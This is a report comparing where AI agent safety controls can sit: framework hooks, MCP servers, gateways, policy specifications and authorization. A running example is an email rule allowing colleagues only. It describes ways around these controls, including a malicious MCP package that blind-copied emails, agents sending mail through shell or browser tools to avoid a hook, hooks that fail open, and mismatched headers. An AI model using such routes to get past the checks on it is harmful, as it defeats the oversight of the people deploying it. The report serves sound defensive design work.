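# Should AI agent safety controls be built into each framework or set by shared open standards?

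## Agents, frameworks, protocols and the controls in question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools. A tool is a named function, such as one that searches a database or sends an email, and a tool call is the model's request to run that function with given arguments. A safety control is any mechanism that blocks, limits, records or stops an agent's actions, or holds them for approval.

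Developers usually get the loop from an agent framework, a software library such as LangChain, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK, and they tend to write their controls there too. When Microsoft introduced an alternative in June 2026, it described teams that embed rules "in prompts, application code, or framework-specific hooks". A hook is a point in the loop where a framework lets outside code inspect or stop the next step. Companies, banks, security bodies and foundations are now trying to move some of this work into shared protocols, common formats for rules and open-source code. People disagree about whether they should and which controls can be moved.

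This report's running example is a rule that an office agent may email colleagues but nobody outside the company. Microsoft uses almost the same rule to demonstrate its own system. The rule is very simple, but it is still not obvious where to put it.

### From a request to a sent email

Suppose an employee types "Send Maria in legal the draft contract" into an application that the company or a software vendor built with an agent framework. The framework sends the model this message, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, each with a description and a schema for its arguments.

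The model, which a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI supplies, can request a message to Maria but does not send it. Under the contract in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, application code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Here the request would name a tool, perhaps `send_email`, and give a recipient, a subject and a body. Web search and a few other tools are exceptions because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. A search has usually already happened by the time the application receives anything. The application's developers can leave such a tool switched off, but they cannot refuse a particular search.

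For an ordinary tool, the framework may call a function that the application's developers wrote, or it may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services.

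In MCP, the application is called the host. It contains one client for each server, and these clients normally come from a software library. A client sends a `tools/list` message to get a list of the server's tools, then calls a tool by sending `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Since the Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July, a call over the web also carries its method and tool name in the headers, which equipment along the route can read without reading the message body.

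The MCP server turns the call into a request the email service accepts. The email provider or the company may have written that server, or a stranger may have published it. The service delivers the message, and a result passes back through the server, client and framework to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes its answer.

The parts hold very different amounts of information. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers receive only what they need for their job. The email server gets Maria's address and the text, but not the employee's original request or the list of files the agent opened before writing. This is good for privacy, but it limits what a check at the server can determine.

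### Kinds of control

Controls on this path do four different jobs. Some prevent the call to an outside address from running. Others ask a person to approve the call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. MCP's *Tools* (2026) also lets a server pause a call by returning an "input required" result, after which the client collects the missing input and sends the call again.

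Other controls record what happened. The NSA guidance recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The remaining controls stop a running agent by cancelling a call, cutting off its access or ending the run.

For email, it matters a good deal whether a control acts before or after the message is sent, because nobody can unsend it. If an agent leaks a contract by email, a log entry or a stop button comes too late to prevent that leak, though either may prevent another. Reading a file is different, since a person may still be able to interrupt the agent before it sends the contents anywhere.

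A check can also break. If the program that looks up company addresses crashes, the agent either sends the email anyway or fails closed, meaning it refuses to send. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a server that sits between agents and tools, requires every component to deny on error. Under this rule, a fault in the address lookup stops all the agent's email, including email to colleagues.

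### Where the email rule could go

The first five rows of the table list the places where Microsoft says teams put such rules today, with the weakness it gives for each. The other rows are based on the path the call takes.

| Place | What the email rule looks like there | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | A sentence forbidding outside mail | The model reads it in the same stream as text an attacker may have written |
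| Application code | A test of the recipient's domain inside the sending function | Hard to audit, and hard to reuse when a team changes framework |
| Classifier | A filter that flags sensitive text | Often receives the text alone, without the tool about to run |
| Framework hook | A function that runs before each tool call and refuses outside addresses | Developers must rewrite it for every framework |
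| Policy engine, a program that takes structured facts and written rules and returns a decision | A written rule about recipients | Has no model of the agent's loop, so other code must decide when to consult it |
| Gateway, a server between agents and tools | A refusal of any `tools/call` message with an outside address | Receives the traffic without the conversation behind it |
| MCP server | A sending tool that accepts only company addresses | Governs its own tools and no others |
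| Email service or outgoing filter | A block on delivery outside the company | Needs a way to tell the agent's mail from the employee's |

Employees email outsiders all day, so a company cannot simply block external email. If the agent sends from the employee's own account, its messages look the same to the mail system as the employee's.

The case of postmark-mcp, an MCP server that the security firm Koi Security reported on in September 2025, shows how much the position of a check matters. A developer had copied the code of the genuine server, which the email service Postmark maintains, and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. Fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that blind-copied every email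 to the developer. The public vulnerability database OSV lists the package as malicious under *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

If the email rule is in a framework hook and the office agent runs with that package, the hook receives a call addressed to Maria, finds a company address and allows it. A gateway in front of the server would allow it too, and so would a careful employee who reads the confirmation prompt. The server adds the outside recipient after all three checks. Only a check on what leaves the server could catch it, such as a filter that reads outgoing requests or a restriction at the email service.

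### Four things people call a standard

Arguments about open standards for agents often go wrong because the word covers four kinds of object.

A protocol defines the messages that two programs exchange and what each must do with them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, specifies how Maria's address travels from client to server but leaves the decision about whether the agent may write to her with the host. The Model Context Protocol overview sets out principles of consent and tool safety, but says that MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

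A policy specification defines how people write rules, when a program checks them and what results the check can return. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, for example, a file ties a rule to a point in the agent's loop, such as just before a tool call, and the check returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate to a person. Developers can use the specification to move the email rule from one framework to another, but the application that hosts the agent still has to request the verdict and enforce it.

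Reference code, or a reference implementation, is working software published with a specification to show how software that follows it should behave. Microsoft publishes such code for its specification and treats any departure from the written text as a bug. It also publishes conformance tests, which are fixed inputs with required outputs, to check that versions in different programming languages reach the same verdicts. Many people will run reference code without reading the specification, so any flaws in the code will spread with it.

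A control catalogue is a published list of risks and the measures meant to reduce them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, a Coalition for Secure AI draft dated 8 January 2026, is an example. A security team reads the catalogue, which is not executable code, and decides what to build or buy. An auditor may later compare the result with the list.

A vendor that advertises support for an open standard may mean that its product can exchange messages with other products, accepts portable rules, or contains some shared code, or that somebody has worked through a checklist. Only some of these would keep the draft contract inside the company.

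### Two older design principles

Computer scientists faced versions of this problem long before language models, and two of their principles are useful for judging where to put a control. The principles sometimes support different answers.

The reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study was concerned with malicious users who already have legitimate access and can write programs. It proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism had to meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must invoke it every time. It must also be small enough for people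 to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could justify certifying that it works.

Anderson then applied the conditions to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to hand some jobs, such as input and output, to the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also broken in several times already, so the system did not meet the condition of resisting tampering. In the second volume of the study, Anderson stated explicitly that the check must cover the operating system itself.

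*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, lists complete mediation, a check on every access, among its design principles. For an agent, this means that every action must pass through the check. Suppose a hook inspects every call to `send_email`, but the agent also has a tool for running shell commands or controlling a browser, both of which Anthropic lists among common tools. The agent can then send mail from the command line or through a webmail page without triggering the hook. If the agent can edit the file that contains the rule, the tamper-proof condition fails as well. The model is also a poor monitor because nobody can test a large language model completely.

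*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern form of the idea. When the agent proposes a tool call *t* while its environment is in state *s*, the monitor holds the call, computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), and applies a policy Π that returns Allow or Block. If the policy returns Block, the tool does not run, the state remains *s* and the agent receives an explanation. If it returns Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

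This works well when the facts are certain, as an email domain is, but many useful rules depend on guesses. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to send text to an outside service, and the text draws on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the chance that they contain proprietary information at 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 clears both. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute an upper limit on the risk of the whole sequence and compare that with the threshold. Their guarantee still depends on Anderson's condition that an attacker cannot bypass the monitor.

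*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a communication system cannot completely provide a function that needs the knowledge and help of the applications at its ends. Its main example is a file transfer. The network can check each packet, but the file may also be damaged on a disk, in memory or by the copying software. The receiving program therefore has to read the stored copy back, compute its checksum and compare it with the original's. With that check in place, a more reliable network saves some retries but does not make the transfer more correct.

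They described a failure at their own university, MIT. A network there checked data on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined its local networks, and programmers assumed that this was enough. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data internally. The data passed the check on each hop, but the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts. The malicious email server also did its damage inside a node, after an entry check that would have found nothing wrong.

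For agents, the argument depends on what information is needed to enforce a rule. A "colleagues only" rule requires the recipient's address and a list of company domains, so a gateway can enforce it on every call that passes through. A rule against sending confidential material to suppliers is harder to enforce there, because the gateway may not have a record of what the agent read earlier. Microsoft makes the same point about access to the chat service Slack, noting that a credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document. Enforcing such rules requires either running the check where the agent's history is kept or sending that history to wherever the check runs.

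Saltzer and colleagues called the end-to-end argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and they saw a use for encrypting all traffic in the network as a firewall against a misbehaving user or program at one end. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions is such a program. Complete mediation favours a check outside the agent, where the agent cannot avoid or alter it, while the end-to-end argument favours a check close to the conversation, where the relevant facts are available. Much of the disagreement about agent controls is over how much weight to give each principle.

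### The main positions

Supporters of building controls into frameworks point first to the information available there. The framework holds the conversation, runs the agent's loop, and already offers hooks just before a tool call. Developers who know what their agent is for can write precise rules in those hooks without waiting for others to agree on a format.

Microsoft argues for shared layers so that a company using several frameworks does not have to write the same rule several times, and its security team can write, version and audit rules in one place. CrewAI, itself a framework maker, supports Microsoft's specification, arguing that guardrails should be portable and not belong to a single vendor.

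A third group would divide the work. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a design in which a framework, a gateway and MCP's pause-and-resend exchange each handle part of a human approval. In Microsoft's own design, too, the framework still runs the loop and the host application still carries out the verdict.

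## Controls built into each agent framework

The easiest way to give the office agent its email rule is to add a sentence to the system prompt. In April 2026, Microsoft published a small test of such instructions in an article introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package that checks tool calls. The test used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, covering risks from a list for agents published by the security foundation OWASP. When the model had only written safety instructions to restrain it, the rate of policy violations was 26.67%.

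Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, which would be 12 of the 45. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 41%, even if the prompts were a random draw from the attacks that agents face. The article does not name the model, and another model might do much better or worse. Still, a rule against sending contracts to strangers has to hold when somebody is trying to break it, so any rate in that range is far too high. The test supports Microsoft's conclusion that a prompt is not a security boundary, but it doesn't help a company choose between framework hooks and a shared standard, because Microsoft did not compare them.

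### How a hook stops a call

A framework hook can be more reliable than a prompt because it does not rely on the model to obey. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes the sequence hooks follow in the Claude Agent SDK, the company's kit for building agents.

When the model requests a tool, the SDK fires an event called `PreToolUse`. It collects the functions that the developers registered for that event and drops any whose filter does not match the tool's name. The remaining functions receive the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the session. Each returns a decision, and the SDK acts on it. For the office agent, a minimal function would look like this:

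```python
async def colleagues_only(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
    recipient = input_data["tool_input"].get("to", "")
    if recipient.endswith("@example.com"):
        return {}
    return {
        "hookSpecificOutput": {
            "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
            "permissionDecision": "deny",
            "permissionDecisionReason": "This agent may email colleagues only",
        }
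    }
```

If the address belongs to the company, the empty answer passes the call on to any remaining checks. Otherwise the SDK does not run the tool, and it tells the model why so that the model does not simply try again. The function could also return "ask", which asks a person to decide, or "defer", which ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. It can also rewrite the arguments. One of Anthropic's examples redirects every file the agent writes into a sandbox directory. When several functions match, they run in parallel and the SDK applies the strictest answer, so one denial stops the call.

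The function above reads only the `to` field, so the agent could still copy in an outsider. It also accepts a string of two addresses whenever the last one belongs to a colleague. Fixing these flaws takes a few lines, but whoever writes the rule for the company's next framework has to remember to handle both cases there too.

Some evidence suggests that a check at this point holds up under attack. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a contest with a $5,000 bounty in which people tried to manipulate agents into unauthorised actions, across 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions. When the policy was permissive, attackers managed to talk the model round 74.6% of the time, but a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts when software at the hook enforced a restrictive one.

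Uchibeke's company develops the software, and part of the result follows from the software's design. If a rule forbids a payment and the framework always calls the hook, the payment is blocked however thoroughly an attacker has persuaded the model. The contest tested whether anyone would find a way around the check, and nobody did.

Neither experiment compares frameworks. To do that, researchers would need to test the same model, tools, rule and attacks in two frameworks and count the unsafe calls that ran in each. The counts would probably differ, because the frameworks' checks cover different tools and behave differently when they break.

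### Four frameworks compared

The table below is based on the developers' own documentation, including OpenAI's *Guardrails*, LangChain's *Custom middleware* and Google's *Types of Callbacks*. As those titles suggest, each company has its own word for a function that runs at a hook. The information on the approval method in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) comes from an unofficial guide, codehalwell's *Callbacks and Plugins*.

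| Framework | Check that can stop a tool call | Tools it covers | If the check breaks | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | `PreToolUse` hook: allow, deny, ask, defer or rewrite | Built-in tools and MCP tools | A function that times out blocks the call | `canUseTool` function, which runs only if no earlier step has decided |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool guardrail: allow, reject with a message, or halt the run | Functions the developers wrote; not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in shell, computer and patch tools | For security work, OpenAI advises refusing if a review times out | The run pauses and returns a state that the application can save and resume |
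| LangChain | `wrap_tool_call` middleware: run the tool, skip it or retry it | Each tool call | Depends on the error handling that the developers write | A person approves, edits or rejects the call, or answers in the tool's place |
| Google ADK | Callbacks or plugins that run before the tool and can prevent it | Tool calls, with separate callbacks for model calls | In Python, a wrongly named parameter raises an error at runtime | `request_confirmation()` in the tool's context |

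Google recommends plugins over callbacks for security rules. A plugin applies across the whole application, so developers do not have to attach the email rule to each agent. CrewAI also has a hook that runs before tool calls. *Agent framework security*, a comparison by Arcjet, lists it as `PRE_TOOL_CALL`. Arcjet sells an add-on check for agents.

OpenAI's tool guardrails do not cover the built-in shell, so an agent can use it to get around the email rule even if `send_email` has a guardrail. Tool guardrails also do not apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. According to Arcjet, developers can attach tool guardrails to MCP servers that run locally, but not to MCP tools that OpenAI hosts.

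Many hooks only let developers observe what an agent does. The Claude Agent SDK has 33 hook events in TypeScript and 10 in Python. `PostToolUse`, available in both, runs after a tool has finished. It can replace the result before the model reads it, so it can keep the model from seeing a file the agent should not have opened, but it cannot undo an action such as sending an email.

The names of controls can also mislead. An "input guardrail" in the OpenAI Agents SDK examines the user's message, although it sounds like a check on what goes into a tool. It runs only for the first agent in a chain. By default it runs alongside the model, so the agent may already have used its tools by the time the guardrail trips. Developers can set `runInParallel` to false so that the guardrail finishes before the model starts.

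This is the wrong check for the office agent because the employee's request to write to Maria is harmless, and an outside address might come from a document the agent opens several steps later. For developers who need to check every custom tool call, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

The Claude Agent SDK's `Stop` event is similarly easy to misunderstand. It fires when the agent is about to finish, and a hook that blocks it keeps the agent working. A developer who tried to use such a block as an emergency stop would keep the agent running instead.

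### When the check itself breaks

A framework can handle failures in two different ways under the same event name. If a Python or TypeScript function on `PreToolUse` exceeds its time limit, ten minutes by default, the Claude Agent SDK does not run the tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets people attach a shell script to `PreToolUse`, but if the script times out, the call normally continues to the ordinary permission checks.

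A script with a mistyped path never starts, so every call goes through unchecked, with an error notice. A script that starts and then fails may not block the call either. Unix programs conventionally signal failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code blocks the call only on exit code 2, unless the script has printed a valid decision. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to "block" to stop the call when a script fails in these ways.

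Without that setting, the result can depend on what else is installed on the computer. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a command-line program, a failing script can block the call. Once somebody installs Git for Windows, a version-control tool, a failing script no longer blocks the call, which could weaken a company's email rule.

Letting the action continue after a hook fails is sensible for many hooks. If a script that posts notifications to Slack crashes, few people would want the agent to stop work. But developers use the same mechanism for notifications and for security rules, which need opposite defaults. LangChain advises developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent. Someone could follow that advice by catching the error and running the tool anyway, but then the email rule would not be enforced whenever the company's address lookup was down. Catching the error and refusing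 the call would also keep the agent from crashing.

The vocabulary can be confusing, as in OpenAI's separate Guardrails library. In the version documented in 2025, a guardrail that could not run, for example because of an invalid model name, reported by default that it had found nothing wrong. OpenAI called this "fail-safe mode". Developers who wanted an error instead had to turn on "fail-secure mode".

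Add-on products inherit these differences and can add their own. When Arcjet's service cannot evaluate a policy, its wrappers for agent frameworks refuse the call by default, but the service returns "allow" to a developer who calls it directly. Arcjet's software raises different errors for a refusal and an outage in LangChain's Python version, but the same error for both in CrewAI, where a security team that counts those errors could mistake an outage for a wave of attacks.

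### Waiting for a person

An approval can take hours, so the framework has to save the run and resume it later. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run stops and returns the pending call with a `state` object, which the application can store. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the application records the decision and resumes the same run. This also works when the request comes from an agent deeper in the workflow.

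LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a similar design with more choices. A reviewer can approve a call, edit its arguments, reject it or "respond". The last option is meant for tools that ask a person something, and LangChain treats the response as a successful result from the tool. If a reviewer uses it to write "don't send this" about an email, the model may therefore treat the email as sent.

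LangChain also lets developers set a condition for which tool calls pause for approval, and it checks that condition again when the run resumes. Suppose the office agent needs approval to send emails outside working hours. It tries to send one at eight in the evening, and a manager rejects it at nine the next morning. The condition is now false, so LangChain ignores the rejection and sends the email. The company's documentation warns that the condition must return the same result both times, but the working-hours rule would seem reasonable to a developer who had not read the warning.

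For each tool call, the Claude Agent SDK runs hooks first, then checks, in order, rules that deny the call, rules that require asking the user, the session's general permission mode, and rules that allow the call. The SDK calls `canUseTool`, the function in which an application usually asks the user, only if none of these steps determines whether the tool call may proceed.

A developer might add `send_email` to the list of allowed tools to avoid having to approve emails to colleagues. The application would then also send emails to outsiders without approval. The TypeScript version prints a warning when it detects such a setup, and Anthropic recommends a `PreToolUse` hook for checks that must cover calls approved in advance. A denial from that hook holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode, which otherwise approves almost everything.

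Arcjet argues that human approval is not a security policy, because pausing a call does not evaluate any rule and an unattended run stalls. Arcjet sells the automatic alternative, but its point applies to the email example. A rule can decide about outside addresses automatically, leaving reviewers with fewer prompts to click through and more attention for the contract that a supplier does need to see.

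### What the framework knows

The best argument for keeping controls in the framework is still that they have access to the conversation there. LangChain's middleware, for example, receives the agent's state, including the messages so far, and can add its own fields. Developers could use one hook to set a `read_confidential` field when the agent opens a document marked confidential, and another to block external email for the rest of the session if that field is true. According to Google, ADK callbacks can also check a tool's arguments against the agent's state.

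Shared layers can lack this history. In April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit evaluated tool calls one at a time and could not detect a harmful sequence of individually permissible calls. Microsoft planned to add this ability. The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft introduced two months later, can take earlier calls and data labels into account, but only if the host application includes them in the snapshot it supplies.

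A framework's own record of the session can also be incomplete. Claude Code gives each hook the location of the conversation's transcript, but it writes the file in the background, so the latest messages may be missing when the hook runs. A rule that searches the transcript for confidential documents could miss one the agent just opened. A field that the application itself updates, as in the LangChain example, avoids this delay.

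Framework developers can also update their controls as quickly as they change their agents. Claude Code's Monitor tool gives an agent a second way to run shell commands, besides the Bash tool. Since version 2.1.314, hooks written for Bash also run on commands started through Monitor, and can deny them. Anthropic controls both the tool and the hook system, so it could make this change without anyone else's agreement. A standards group would have had to learn about the new route, agree on how to describe it and wait for others to implement the change.

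Fast changes to a control can create work for the people who rely on it. Before version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, a tool call could still go ahead if the user interrupted the session while a `PreToolUse` function was checking it. Anthropic's fix was clearly an improvement, but a security team that had tested the email rule on the old version would need to test it again to know how it now behaved.

### One rule, many versions

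Uchibeke's own integrations attach the same check to a different hook in each framework: `PreToolUse` in Claude Code, `beforeShellExecution` in the code editor Cursor, a `before_tool_call` decorator in CrewAI and an `on_tool_start` callback in LangChain. LangChain's middleware offers another place for it, `wrap_tool_call`. Developers rewriting a rule for each framework have to find the right hook, then do the harder work of finding out which tools it covers, what happens when there is an error and whether an earlier approval can skip the check.

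Teams may get no warning if they make a mistake. Arcjet reports that a team copying its helper code from one project to another can end up with a check that never runs, because a helper that exists for one framework may not exist for the next. A check can also stop running within a single product. Claude Code identifies an MCP tool by a name such as `mcp__mail__send_email`, and a hook can filter on that name. If a company later packages the same mail server in a plugin called `office`, the tool's name becomes `mcp__plugin_office_mail__send_email`. The old filter no longer matches, so the hook no longer limits whom the agent can email.

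Central control is possible within a single product. Administrators can install hooks in Claude Code that users cannot turn off from their own settings. These hooks give a security team a reliable view of its Claude Code users, but they do not cover a LangChain agent in another department. To find out whether that agent follows the email rule, someone has to read its code and probably test it.

A company also needs its rules to keep working if it moves to another framework or a developer stops maintaining the one it uses, but the hooks are tied to the old code. The company can copy the test of the recipient's address in a few minutes, but rebuilding the behaviour around it takes longer, including what happens on a timeout and who can approve an exception. Runs that are waiting for a person are also a problem, because OpenAI and LangChain each save a paused run in a form that their own software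 resumes. A company would probably want to settle every pending approval before switching.

Some vendors now adapt controls to each framework so that their customers don't have to. Arcjet supplies adapters for 15 frameworks, and Microsoft's toolkit has integrations for more than 20. Someone still has to update each adapter when its framework changes its hooks, which could happen in any release. The adapters also depend on the framework correctly calling the hook before each tool runs, which Uchibeke states as an assumption.

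## What the Model Context Protocol requires and what it leaves to others

A company whose agents use several frameworks would rather write the email rule once, at a point that all the agents' calls pass through. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an obvious candidate. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries. A rule in the protocol would still miss any call that doesn't go through MCP, such as a command run in an agent's built-in shell.

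In the Model Context Protocol specification, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and under the overview's own conventions the word has formal force only in capitals. The formal rules for tools use SHOULD when they cover a person's ability to refuse a call, so that ability is recommended but not required.

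A protocol can enforce a rule only if the party receiving a message can check that the rule was followed. This is why MCP, as its overview acknowledges, cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The mail server can detect that a request is missing its protocol version and must reject it, but nothing in a `tools/call` request proves that the host asked anyone for approval.

### One email, message by message

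The table follows the office agent's email to Maria under the release of 28 July 2026.

| Step | MUST | SHOULD | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The server supports `server/discover`; every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities | Client and server give their names and versions | Whether the client uses discovery before its first call |
| List of tools | The server gives every connection the same list, but may vary it by the caller's credentials; the client distrusts labels on tools unless it trusts the server | The server tells subscribed clients when the list changes | Whether a changed tool needs fresh approval |
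| Call | The server validates inputs, controls access and limits the rate of calls | The client shows the user the inputs, asks before sensitive operations, sets a time limit and logs the call | Which operations are sensitive |
| Result | The server sanitises its output and keeps to any output schema it has declared | The client validates the result before the model reads it | What to look for in the text |
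| "Input required" reply | The client returns the server's saved state unchanged; the server rejects altered state that could affect access | The server ties the state to one user, one request and a short period | Whether a person gives the answer |

When an agent calls a tool, the protocol sets firm requirements for the server but only recommends that the client ask the user for confirmation, show the tool's inputs and log the call. For a company deploying the agent, this is the wrong way round, because the company controls its own client and may know little about the server. The malicious postmark-mcp package could have validated every input and still blind-copied the email to its developer. A tester also can't check a requirement to "implement proper access controls" without knowing which access the company considers proper.

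Discovery gives the server no reliable way to tell who is calling. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the names in messages are self-reported and unverified, and that implementers should not base security decisions on them. If a mail server relaxed its rule for a client called "legal-archive", any program could get the same treatment by using that name.

The list of tools is more promising because a server may vary it by the caller's credentials. The server's author could split `send_email` into one tool for colleagues and another for outsiders, and list the second only for callers with permission to use it. The office agent's model would not be shown the second tool, so it would be harder for a malicious document to get the model to use it. The server would still need to refuse calls from anyone without permission who guessed the tool's name.

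The July release also helps companies that prefer a gateway, because it lets a server mark an argument for the client to copy into the web headers, next to the tool's name. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for tools, however, server developers should not mark personal data, such as the recipient's address, because machines along the route can read the headers. Servers can also mark only single values, which rules out a list of recipients. A gateway that enforces the email rule therefore still has to read the request body.

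A gateway should check that a call's headers match its body, even though the release announcement invites gateways to authorise calls from the headers alone. Otherwise, a hostile client could name a harmless tool in the header and `send_email` in the body. The specification defines an error for such mismatches. SecurityWeek, reporting an analysis by the network company Akamai, listed them among the flaws that could let a call bypass security controls.

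If the mail server refuses an outside address, it normally returns a result marked as an error, which the client should pass to the model so the model can correct the mistake and retry. This works well for a mistyped date, but after a refused recipient the model could try another address or another tool, so the same rule needs to cover every other way of sending the message.

### When the server asks for a person

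A mail server might allow outside email if someone confirms it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it can answer the first call with a result like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_outside": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Send this contract outside the company?",
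        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approved"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "protected-state"
}
```

The first request ends there. The client collects the answer, then sends the whole call again under a new identifier, with the answer and the unchanged `requestState` attached. The server can keep everything it needs in that field, so a different machine can handle the second call. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the release announcement that its tools could now ask users before creating a paid project or running a query that deletes data.

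The server must treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects access, the server must protect it against tampering, for example with a cryptographic code that no longer matches if anyone alters the content. The protected state should also include the user, an expiry time and a digest of the request's important arguments, so that nobody can use the approval for one email to send another. Someone could still submit the same approved email twice before the approval expires, so a server that needs each approval to work only once must keep track of which ones have been used.

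However, none of this proves that a person approved the call. The specification describes the client as gathering information "from the user or other sources", and `"approved": true` looks the same whether a manager clicked a button or a script filled in the form. The exchange is useful when the company trusts its client and wants the server to decide which calls need approval, but it does not protect the server from a compromised client.

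A client may also have no way to ask the user. The server must not send the question then, and if it cannot proceed without an answer, it must return an error. The outside email then stays unsent, provided the server's author required confirmation before sending.

### Authorization through the revisions

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, a standard that lets a person allow one application to act on their account in another. The agent's client first contacts the mail server without credentials. The server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorization server, where the employee approves access in a browser. The client then receives a token and attaches it to every later request.

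Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers reached over the web should follow its rules if they support authorization, while servers that run as a local process should instead take their credentials from the computer's environment. The June 2025 revision did the same (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Successive revisions have tightened what implementers must do once they choose to support authorization.

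Before June 2025, a client could fall back on guessing where to request a token, using standard addresses such as `/authorize`. Descope, which sells login software, says the June revision removed this fallback and required servers to publish the location of their authorization server. Since that revision, a client must also name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for another. Without this check, a malicious calendar server could use the token it receives from the agent to send email.

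The July 2026 release addressed the risk that a client will confuse one authorization server with another, which MCP makes more likely. An ordinary web application might use one authorization server, but an agent's client may use a dozen and discover some of them while running. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that an attacker who can make the client attribute a response to the wrong server doesn't have to break any cryptography. Authorization servers should now include their identifier in the response, and clients must compare any identifier they receive with the one they recorded at the start. Clients must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate.

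The new rules help less with older servers. If an authorization server neither sends its identifier nor advertises that it will, an up-to-date client proceeds without the comparison. The maintainers expect to require the identifier in a later revision, but for now they have chosen to allow servers that don't send it. A new client can request a token for one particular mail server, but it cannot make an old mail server check which server a stolen token was meant for.

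Upgrades are also slow. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, wrote in July 2026 that most enterprises were running the November 2025 revision. WorkOS (2026), another seller of login software, reported in September that many implementers still omitted token checks that had been mandatory for 15 months. The NSA said in its May 2026 guidance that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. Nobody is likely to update those servers to meet the next revision.

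These rules do not cover local servers. If postmark-mcp runs on an employee's computer, it takes its mail credentials from the environment. Even a perfect OAuth check elsewhere would not have stopped it from sending a copy of Maria's contract to its developer.

For a web-based mail server, though, authorization is a better way to get approval than the form above. A server can use a call's arguments to decide which permissions the call needs. It could accept email to colleagues under a `mail:internal` permission and reject email to outside addresses with an "insufficient scope" error that lists `mail:external` as the required permission. The client should then send the employee back to the authorization server. If the employee approves, the mail server receives a token it can verify, which is much stronger evidence than a claim of approval from the client. But the new token would cover every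 outside email until it expired, so a company that wants approval for each message would need a further check.

### Which agent is calling?

This arrangement assumes that somebody is at a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, acknowledged in August that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for an absent user, or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. A mail server can't use such a key to distinguish the office agent from another program with a copy.

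The maintainers put this work "on the horizon" in Model Context Protocol's March roadmap and made it a priority in August. They plan to finish rules for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, under which a caller signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. They also plan to let a server accept the identity a cloud platform already gives to a running program, and to define how an agent acts under an identity a user has delegated to it. A working group for this was still forming.

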